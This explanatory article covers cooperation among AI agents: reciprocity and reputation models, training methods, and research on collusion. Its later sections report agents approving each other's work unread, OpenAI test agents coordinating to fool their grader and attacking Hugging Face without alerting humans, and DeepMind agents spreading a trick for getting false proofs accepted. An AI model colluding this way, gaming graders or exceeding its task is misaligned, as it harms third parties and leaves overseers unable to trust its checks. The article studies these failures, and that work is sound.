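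The programme has since turned towards the safety of large numbers of agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) is a joint project with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. The call for proposals, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents behave, ways to detect and stop harmful behaviour, and better tools for identity, reputation and commitment. It excludes simple games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. Most experiments on training agents to cooperate use such games, so a method that works in them may not work in a real market.

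### Recognising a returning partner

Direct reciprocity requires an agent to have a record of whether it has dealt with a partner before and what happened. For a language model, a program has to store that record and add it to the prompt. The partner also needs a name that it can't easily change.

The repeated donation game shows how reliable recognition has to be. Suppose an agent helps every partner except those it recognises as having refused to help it last time. It recognises a returning partner with probability p, and otherwise treats the partner as new and helps. Two such agents always help each other, so each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) on average, where w is again the chance of another round.

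A defector receives b in the first round. In each later round, it receives b only if the agent fails to recognise it, which happens with probability 1 − p. There are w/(1 − w) later rounds on average, so the defector earns

b + (1 − p)b × w/(1 − w) = b(1 − wp)/(1 − w).

Cooperators do better than this if b − c > b(1 − wp), which simplifies to

wp > c/b.

In other words, refusing to help saves c now, but loses b in the next round only if there is one and the partner recognises the defector. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the average totals are:

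| Chance of recognition (p) | wp | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 20 | 21.9 |
| 0.37 | 0.33 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 20 | 3 |

Cooperation therefore fails at p = 0.3 and holds at p = 0.5. This assumes that agents treat unrecognised partners as new and help them. If they refused all strangers, defectors would gain nothing, but cooperators would never start helping one another.

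An agent could also begin with small favours, as vampire bats groom a stranger before they feed it. Suppose it gives unrecognised partners a third of the usual help, at a third of the cost, and permanently refuses anyone it recognises as a past defector. At p = 0.3, a cooperator then earns about 10.3 and a defector 7.3. Cooperation survives poor recognition, but cooperators earn about half as much as they would if they could safely trust strangers.

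An AI agent can keep the same name while its behaviour changes. Successive versions of a company's model can differ greatly in how much they cooperate, so the old version's record may be a poor guide to the new one's behaviour. Schmidt Sciences therefore asks for identity systems that still work when owners copy, modify or merge their agents.

Designers must also decide how much an agent should remember and how strongly it should react. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model agents that remember only a fixed number of recent periods. If x measures how far a partner's behaviour departs from a baseline, the agent's reaction is proportional to tanh(κx), where κ sets how sharply it reacts. With κ = 1, tanh(κx) is 0.20 for a departure of 0.2 and 0.96 for a departure of 2. It never exceeds 1, so retaliation can't escalate without end. Agents also react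 less when they trust their partner less, and they lose trust about three times as fast as they gain it. Pant and Yu tested the model in simulations and on the history of Apple's App Store, so their results don't show how language-model agents would behave.

### Records, partner choice and penalties

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice need indirect reciprocity, which requires a shared record and a rule for judging what it contains. In simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, the more of one another's games players could watch, the fewer rounds each pair needed for cooperation to succeed. A marketplace where agents seldom meet again would therefore need especially good public records.

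Some mistakes in these records do more damage than others. In Wei and colleagues' model of three-player public goods games, giving someone a bad reputation by mistake was about as harmful as an accidental defection. Reducing mistaken good reputations helped less, adding only rules that supported low levels of cooperation. This suggests that a marketplace should check complaints carefully before it marks an agent as bad. It should also give agents a way to regain good standing. Under the twelve judging rules that could trap a population in bad reputations, a player in bad standing who met two others in bad standing stayed in bad standing whatever it did.

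Wei and colleagues also examined the rules that language models seem to use. The models were more likely to punish by defecting when they had more information about other players' reputations. But they didn't fully follow the strict rule that worked best in the simulations, which was to withhold help if even one partner was bad.

False ratings are also a problem for agents, because one owner can create many accounts. Suppose ten real customers give an agent an average of two stars out of five. If its owner adds forty fake customers who each give five stars, the average rises to 4.4. Computer scientists call this a **Sybil attack**. Designers of a shared record need to limit how many accounts an owner can create, or give less weight to ratings from untraceable accounts.

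Partner choice may be easier for software than for animals, because a program can compare many partners quickly. In the cleaner-fish example, a client did better to stay with a bad cleaner when only one in ten was good. If searching had reduced its payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would have done better to leave. The nearest equivalent to partner choice in Schmidt Sciences' agenda is admission control, in which a platform checks agents before it lets them deal with others. But an agent that can't join a platform may have nowhere else to trade, so whoever sets the admission rules has a great deal of power over the agent's owner.

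Penalties are also fairly easy to automate. A platform could require each agent to leave a deposit and take it away if the agent breaks an agreement. If defecting saves an agent 1 and the platform detects half of all defections, the deposit must be worth more than 2 to deter defection. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points out that designers of AI systems can decide who pays for punishing a defector. For instance, the platform could pay, so that no agent would be tempted to leave punishment to others. The platform's owner could still take deposits unfairly, so someone would have to check the platform too.

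### Why agents that learn separately defect

Records and penalties only help if agents respond to them, and training can make agents less cooperative. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Developers normally train each agent to maximise its own reward.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of harm caused by systems pursuing separate goals. Programs collecting training data from small code-hosting websites sent so many requests that they accidentally took some of the sites down. Each program's owner gained by downloading more, but nobody could download from a site that was down.

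The donation game shows how learning can produce such results. Suppose two agents start by helping or refusing at random. Helping then earns 0.5 on average and refusing earns 1.5, as in a half-and-half population. Training therefore makes both agents more likely to refuse, until each almost always refuses and an occasional act of help earns −1. Each learns as if its partner's behavior were fixed, so neither learns that reciprocity would encourage the other to help.

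Language models begin with some cooperative habits, but ordinary training can remove them. Piche and colleagues trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games. All of them ended up playing greedily, including those that had cooperated more at the start. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model, which was set to use little reasoning, accepted this.

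### Rewarding the team

The simplest remedy is to reward all the agents for their combined result. The closest biological counterpart is the shared fate of cells in a body, where a cell's genes usually reach the next generation only if the whole body reproduces. A reward that counts a partner's gain as much as the agent's own has the same effect as a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's rule, so helping is worthwhile whenever the partner's gain (b) is greater than the agent's loss (c).

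Piche and colleagues tested this with a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they give all ten to whoever values them more, that agent gets 100 and the other gets nothing, so over many rounds each averages 50.

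Agents trained on their combined reward scored 49.9. Those trained only on their own reward scored 27.5, because they honestly revealed their hands but then claimed all the coins. When an agent trained on combined reward played one trained on its own reward, the first scored 17.5 and the second scored 50.6. Training on combined reward had led the agent to cooperate, but not to stop cooperating when its partner defected.

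A company can use team reward safely if it controls every agent involved and keeps outsiders away. An agent that deals with other companies' agents also needs to learn when to withhold help.

### Training agents to influence their partners

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns.

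This can lead to reciprocity. Let a be how much more likely an agent is to help after its partner has helped than after its partner has refused. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a partner that helps loses 1 now and gains an extra 0.9 × a × 3 in the next round, so it learns to help if a is above 0.37. This is the same threshold as for recognition, because an agent can respond only to a partner it recognises.

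An ordinary learner ignores this effect when it adjusts its own behaviour. LOLA includes it by maximising

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where V₁ is the agent's expected total reward, θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' current settings, and Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step is likely to make. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Ordinary learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while LOLA agents mostly learned to play tit-for-tat.

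LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for the other's attempt to shape it. LOLA also needs too much computation for language models, because the amount grows with the square of the number of adjustable settings. A model with ten times as many settings needs about a hundred times the computation.

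Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper method, Advantage Alignment, for language models. It leaves the partner's learning step out of the calculation and changes how strongly training encourages each move. In simplified form, the strength is

A₁ + mA₂.

A₁ is how much better than usual the move turned out for the agent, and A₂ is the same for its partner. The multiplier m depends on how well the agent has been doing recently, and is positive if it has done better than usual and negative if it has done worse.

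Suppose helping leaves the agent 1 point worse off than usual and its partner 3 points better off. The strength is then −1 + 3m, so training encourages helping when m is above one third. This again has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the agent's recent success in place of relatedness. If a partner has been exploiting the agent, m falls below zero and training discourages helping, so the agent gradually learns to reward good partners and withhold help from bad ones.

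In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round, close to full cooperation. Without the extra term, they averaged 1.0, the score for mutual defection. In Trust-and-Split, the agent in each row earned these average rewards per round:

| Trained on | Against self-interested agents | Against team-reward agents | Against Advantage Alignment agents |
|---|---|---|---|
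| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Team reward | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents cooperated less fully than team-trained ones, but lost little to self-interested partners. If these averages held in a population of only Advantage Alignment and self-interested agents, the Advantage Alignment agents would earn more once they made up about a tenth of it. Tit-for-tat similarly needs a minimum number of cooperative partners. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to earn as much as they could against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, and the new agents learned to cooperate.

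The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a rival company would be unlikely to share. But a finished agent doesn't need that information, so a company could train an agent against copies of itself and then use it with other agents. Telling an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the two more complicated games.

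Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained small neural networks on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple players with randomly chosen habits. It had to work out from its partner's moves what kind of player it faced.

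Each network learned from its varied partners to adjust its play during a game. But a player that adjusts is open to **extortion**, in which its partner helps just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps most of the gains. For example, an extortioner might help 60% of the time after its partner helps, and never after a refusal. A partner that always helps then earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8 per round, more than the 0 it would get by always refusing. The extortioner earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4.

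Weis and colleagues checked each step separately. New networks learned to extort a fixed network that adjusted its play. When two of these new networks then trained against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. In the full experiment, networks learned to defect if the researchers removed the simple players or told the networks whom they were facing.

That last result is consistent with the need for recognition, because each network could still remember everything its partner had done in the current game. Cooperation suffered when a label made it unnecessary to learn from those moves. Developers might therefore hide such labels during training and still give agents lasting identities when they are in use. Weis and colleagues think their approach could extend to large language models, which already adjust to what is in their prompts, but their experiments used only small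 networks and one game.

### Where the analogy with evolution breaks

In nature, helpers survive only if helping leaves them enough descendants. An AI agent doesn't need offspring to persist, so a designer can train it to help even when it never gets anything back. This makes some kinds of cooperation much easier to create. But customers can stop using an agent that gives away their money, so competition between companies can bring back the pressure to defect.

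Identical copies are rare among large animals but easy to make in software. If two copies of an agent always make the same choice in the donation game, they earn 2 each by helping and 0 by refusing. A designer choosing one policy for all the copies should make them help. Decision theorists disagree about whether a single copy should reason this way too, since its choice doesn't cause the other's. Copies may also receive different instructions and work for owners with conflicting interests, so sharing a model doesn't guarantee cooperation.

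Copying can also do harm. An animal's cells all inherit any fault in the single cell it grew from, and a thousand agents running on one model share any fault in that model. Someone who finds a way to exploit one agent can probably exploit them all. A successful defector can also multiply in minutes rather than over generations.

Cheap identities mostly hurt cooperation. A vampire bat can't return the next night as a different bat, but an agent's owner can open a new account. One remedy is to charge for each identity. Suppose cooperators keep one name for ten rounds and earn 2 per round, while a defector takes a new name every round and earns 3 each time. With a fee F for each name, cooperating is better if

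20 − F > 30 − 10F,

which means that F must be above about 1.1. But a fee of 1.2 would also take more than half the gain from an honest newcomer that needed to trade only once.

The ability to inspect a partner is the most promising difference. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even if they meet only once. In the donation game, a program could help if its partner's code matches its own and refuse otherwise. Two such programs earn 2 each. An owner who changes one to defect gets 0, because the code no longer matches and the other program refuses. This works like the "green beard" models, in which cooperators recognise each other by a label, except that a defector can't copy the label without also copying the behaviour.

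Real AI agents are much harder to check. Two harmless programs may differ by a single character, and inspecting a language model's billions of numbers doesn't show what it will do in a particular deal. Owners would also have to prove that they were running the code they showed. Schmidt Sciences suggests giving a specific task to a simpler sub-agent whose code others can check, and using cryptography to prove facts about an agent without revealing its secrets. Such tools could also make threats more believable, so the ability to make binding commitments doesn't always lead to cooperation.

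### Learning from human norms

Sydney Levine, a psychologist at New York University, and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, think designers should learn more from how people judge and enforce agreements. In a project at the Centre for Human Progress, they plan to measure how reliably AI agents reason about rules, then test in lifelike simulations which human norms and institutions help groups of agents cooperate.

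The agents' present judgment may be unreliable. In research by Tennant and colleagues that the Centre cites, four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when given the same considerations in a different order. An agent that decides whether a supplier broke a promise shouldn't reach a different verdict because it read the supplier's excuse before the complaint.

Levine and Muthukrishna plan to judge the agents' norms by explicit standards of fairness, such as whether everyone affected could agree to the norm, including people outside the deal. A norm can last without being good, because the sanctions that keep people cooperating can also preserve harmful customs. The standards also matter because agents could learn to cooperate in ways that hurt others.

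Schmidt Sciences rules out projects that apply human reputation systems to AI agents without allowing for copying, easily created identities and the speed at which agents act. Levine and Muthukrishna's plan to test human mechanisms before relying on them fits with that warning. One habit they study, asking "What if everybody did that?", may suit software even better than it suits people. Levine and her colleagues found that young children's moral judgments already fit the logic of this question. For a person, the question is usually imaginary, but a developer whose model runs as thousands of copies can expect many of them to do the same thing. If the developers of the programs that overloaded the code-hosting sites had asked it, they might have limited the number of requests. But an agent trained only to maximise its owner's gain could answer the question correctly and still defect.

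## Who gains and who loses when AI agents cooperate?

Suppose two AI agents trade favours on behalf of their owners. Each gives up 1 so that the other gets 3, so each gains 2. Together the agents gain 4, but someone outside the trade loses 5, so the total falls by 1. The damage grows with every round in which they reciprocate. If both play tit-for-tat for ten rounds, each gains 20, the outsider loses 50, and the total falls by 10.

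The conditions for cooperation to survive depend on b, c and the chance of meeting or recognising a partner again, but not on the harm this does to outsiders. If each favour does harm h to outsiders, it raises the total payoff, counting outsiders, only when b − c > h. Here b − c is 2 and h is 2.5, so each favour lowers the total by 0.5, but the agents' own payoffs are the same as if h were zero.

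**Collusion** is cooperation between parties at the expense of others they ought to serve or compete with. It can't be identified from the total alone. Two sellers' agents that agree to overcharge a customer are colluding even if the customer, as the outsider, loses only 3 and the total rises by 1. An outsider can also lose without collusion, as when a shop and its supplier work together so well that a rival shop loses business. The problem is older than software. People often favour their own group, and cancer cells can cooperate at the body's expense.

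### People with artificial partners

The owner of a cooperative machine may lose out. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026), Hintze and Adami simulated AI agents joining people in a public goods game. Each of a group's five members could contribute one unit, and contributions were multiplied by r, so contributing was normally worthwhile only if r was at least 5.

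The simulated people were simply probabilities of contributing, and those who earned more left more copies. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each person's four neighbours with AI agents, which did not evolve, and ran each condition 100 times for 10,000 generations. They compared three policies for the agents. With r = 3 and four AI neighbours, a person would earn:

| The agents' policy | If the person contributes | If the person withholds |
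|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 2 | 2.4 |
| Contribute because the person told them to | 2 | 2.4 |
| Copy the person | 2 | 0 |

Agents that always contributed had no effect on people's behaviour, because a person gained the same amount from them whether or not that person gave anything. They raised the overall rate of cooperation only by their own contributions. When people could control the agents, people evolved to make the agents contribute. They also evolved to keep their own units, unless r was high enough to make giving worthwhile.

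Agents that copied people did raise cooperation. If ρ is the share of neighbours that are AI agents, a person who contributes brings in 4ρ extra contributions on average. Contributing then pays if

r(1 + 4ρ)/5 ≥ 1, or r ≥ 5/(1 + 4ρ).

The required multiplier falls from 5 with no agents to 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours are agents, and to 1.67 when half are. The condition is Hamilton's rule again, with ρ, the share of neighbours that are agents, in place of relatedness. With a multiplier of r, the giver loses 1 − r/5, and the other four gain 4r/5 between them.

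The simulation doesn't count what the agents gain or lose. Hintze and Adami compare the second policy to a self-driving car that lets another driver merge. The merging driver loses nothing, but the self-driving car's passengers are delayed. In the table's first two rows, a person who withholds earns 2.4, while each agent's owner would end up with 1.4.

Copying would also be harder in practice. The simulated agents knew exactly how likely a person was to contribute, and each copied only one person at a time. In a group with one contributor and one free rider, an agent can't copy both with a single contribution. According to The Brighter Side of News' *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, the researchers say their results don't transfer directly to the real world.

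People don't always treat artificial partners as generously as human ones. In a Spanish experiment with 346 students, participants in the later repeated games cooperated about 15 points less with artificial partners than with human ones. They expected the artificial partners to cooperate, so distrust can't easily explain the difference. Students may feel less guilty about exploiting a program, or may think that doing so harms nobody. If the program is spending its owner's money, however, the owner loses.

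### When a model judges people

Language models can affect human cooperation even when they take no part in it, because people ask them for advice about one another. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models, most of them now superseded, 43,200 descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. The models were told whether the other person had a good or bad reputation, and had to judge the first person as good or bad.

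Nearly all of them agreed that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. They disagreed about how to judge someone who deals with a bad person. The researchers then simulated a population of 100 people who followed one judging rule, with a benefit five times the cost. When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, the rate of cooperation was:

| Rule | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
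|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. But when opinions were private and people could disagree, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Under stern judging, helping someone whom another observer considers bad gives the helper a bad reputation with that observer, so disagreements multiply. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation whether opinions were private or shared.

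Instructions could shift the models' judgments, but not always in ways a designer would want. Pires and colleagues told some models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, and all of those models moved towards image scoring, which is a good choice if opinions are private but a poor one if they are public. The researchers also got uneven results when they asked models to consider what would happen if everyone used their rule. Llama 3.1 8B then called everybody bad, including people who had helped someone good.

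Nearly all the models' judgments also varied somewhat with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. A shared reputation system that used such a model could therefore disadvantage some people for reasons unrelated to their behavior. However, the effects on cooperation come from simulations, and the researchers did not test whether real people adopt a model's judgments.

### Agents that stop checking each other

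Companies increasingly have one agent check another's work. In September 2026 Xinrui Shi and Diyi Yang of Stanford and Yanzhe Zhang of Georgia Tech released a study of what happens when two agents do this repeatedly. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes the set-up. Pairs of agents worked through ten rounds of tasks such as testing code and querying databases. After each task, each agent had to accept or reject its partner's work, and it was supposed to accept only after reading the partner's complete log.

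The two agents could exchange at most 1,000 characters per round, and the logs averaged 5,289 characters, so they could never both follow the rule and accept the work. But they earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the work's true quality, and most of the work was correct. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PROVE* that if 87% of the work is correct, accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3.

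Across ten models, the partners accepted each other's work without reading it at least once in 94% of the ten-round sequences. This became a settled habit in 79% of the sequences and happened in 66% of all rounds. The agents gained points, but the person relying on their checks was worse off. If 13% of the work is faulty and the agents accept everything, 13% of the approved work is faulty too, as if nobody had checked it.

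The agents did not always do this by agreement. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of trials, but Claude Opus 4.6 agents most often each decided to do so without discussing it. Luo and colleagues trace this to feedback. An agent that followed the rule was repeatedly told that its rejection was wrong, so it wrote itself a note to interpret the rule more loosely. If two agents each learn this on their own, the points each earns for the other are closer to a by-product benefit than to cooperation, though the person who needed the check is no better off.

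Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested how to stop the habit once it had formed. He saved the histories of 45 colluding pairs from three models and restarted each history under different conditions. The figures show how often both agents still accepted unread work:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
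| Agents learn that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty plus a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent didn't reliably stop the collusion either. Without the reward, the newcomer always refused to accept unread work, but its partner usually kept accepting it. With the reward, collusion returned within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, nearly all the Gemini runs and all the DeepSeek runs.

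Wiping the agents' memories ended collusion, but it would also destroy useful cooperation, because agents need memories to reciprocate. Cahyono had better results when he let the agents send complete logs, which removed the original problem. The colluders then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had apparently learned to accept a summary when nothing better was available, not to ignore errors.

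Luo and colleagues changed what training rewards instead. They considered an extra penalty for accepting faulty work, but at 87% accuracy it would have to be more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. At 95% accuracy it would have to be 36 times the reward, because better partners make it more tempting not to check. Their own method therefore pays for evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
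| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

After this training, the rate of collusion in a Qwen model fell from 65% of rounds to 1%. Once it had the log, the model accepted as often as before, so it hadn't simply learned to reject everything. It also didn't start colluding when paired with an untrained partner that accepted unread work, though it didn't change that partner's behaviour. The method only works where a program can verify that the evidence arrived, which is easier for a log than for, say, a supplier's promise.

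### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had been taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. The fullest account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

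About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set, so they worked together on ways to fool the program they thought would grade them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how the grading worked, and gained access to private records. METR never saw them find a general way to cheat, and the check they were most worried about did not exist. The intrusion hurt Hugging Face and gained the agents little or nothing.

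The agents cooperated remarkably well. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, divided up the work, and developed rules for asking one another to wait or stop. When one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could verify who sent them. METR noticed no free riding. Designers want agents to have lasting identities and keep their commitments, and these agents used both in an attack.

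Some agents also ran experiments that could end their run or make their task impossible to complete, because the results might help the others. Certain agents tried to recruit volunteers with little time left and sometimes pressed them to keep their promises. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run, but others urged it to go ahead. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

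That agent believed the grader would disqualify it anyway, so it may have thought it was giving up very little. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing and, by giving that up, can raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.02 expected passes and creates 1. By the logic of Hamilton's rule, the sacrifice is worthwhile if the agent values another's success at more than one fiftieth of its own. But the agent that first proposed one kind of experiment called off its own attempt because it might fail its task.

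METR's account of motives is less certain than its account of events. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the material, and they warn that these AI readers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the transcript they were reading. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, the AI readers labelled 97 as motivated by an interest in the grader and 21 by a wish to help peers or return favours. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

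### Why would an agent give up its own chances?

In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), Tel Aviv University sociologist Or Rubin offers three hypotheses. Developers train models to be agreeable, so an agent may give in when others keep asking. Models are also trained on many human stories of solidarity and sacrifice, and may imitate them. Finally, developers may have rewarded groups of agents for a shared result, which would teach each agent to accept a loss when the group gains more.

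The evidence partly fits each explanation. Agreeableness could explain why some agents gave in under pressure, but it doesn't explain as well why others shared their findings unasked. Human writing could explain the language of altruism in the agents' reasoning, though a model can use such language whatever causes its behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This supports the third explanation, but METR did not investigate that training.

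About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal model. As far as anyone has shown, no selection process had favoured agents that helped their copies in this way, so comparing them to the cells of a body, which sacrifice themselves for their clones, doesn't explain their behaviour. Researchers could test other explanations by giving the same choice to models trained with and without team rewards, varying how hard other agents press them, and mixing copies with agents that run on different models.

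### Telling useful cooperation from collusion

To tell whether agents are colluding, an observer has to know whom they were supposed to serve, what they owed to everyone else, and who was harmed by their success. Measuring how well they cooperate isn't enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, would have scored highly for generosity and coordination.

It helps to ask whether the people affected would accept the arrangement if they knew about it. Hugging Face would not have accepted the attack. The agents that approved unread work are a less clear-cut case, because their rule was impossible to satisfy. An operator who knew this might have changed the rule, and agents that then accepted summaries openly would not have been colluding. The harm came from presenting unchecked work as checked. Secrecy alone isn't a reliable sign of collusion, though. Companies keep legitimate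 deals private, and some of the Gemini agents made their agreements in plain language that anyone with access to the conversation could read.

### Can agents police one another?

*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the best evidence that they might, a Google DeepMind experiment in which one hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could send messages, read each other's accepted proofs and report problems to the organisers. They had instructions not to cheat.

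After the group had solved 37 problems with valid proofs, one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted. The trick spread in about 27 minutes, and the agents used it to claim the remaining 34 problems. Agents shared the trick deliberately through private messages, but the system also published every accepted proof automatically, so other agents could copy it without anyone intending to help them.

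About 9% of the agents cheated from the start, and another 5% joined in after first following the rules. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 agents that knew, 24 objected, nearly two thirds. They warned others, filed reports and proposed better checks, although nobody had told them to. Two of them stopped taking part, giving up any further credit.

The whistleblowers' reports made no difference to the outcome. The whistleblowers couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise a cheat, and nobody read their reports as they came in. The cheats kept everything they had claimed, unlike the free riders whom students could punish.

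The agents in the Hugging Face incident were much less inclined to object. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One refused because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to contact a real researcher under questionable circumstances, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. METR found only three to six possible cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did.

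This contrast may be due partly to differences between the models and partly to the incentives. In DeepMind's experiment, an accepted proof permanently closed a problem, so honest agents lost the chance to solve it whenever a cheater got there first. One whistleblower discovered the trick after losing a difficult problem this way. In OpenAI's test, one agent's cheating took nothing from the others, and a general method would have helped them all. DeepMind's agents also had an obvious place to report cheating, while some of OpenAI's reasoned that they had no way to reach anyone.

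If this explanation is right, some competition between agents makes them better monitors, because cheating then has victims who can notice it. But the same competition for problems also helped turn some honest agents into cheats. Researchers could separate these effects by running the same model with and without competition, and with and without a reporting channel.

Giving agents the power to punish would address the weakness in DeepMind's experiment, but colluding agents could use that power against one that refused to join, as with antisocial punishment among people. It would be safer to let agents report and temporarily block suspicious work, while a person or a separate program with access to the evidence decides on any penalty. A person would have to read the reports in time, which in DeepMind's experiment would have meant in less than half an hour.
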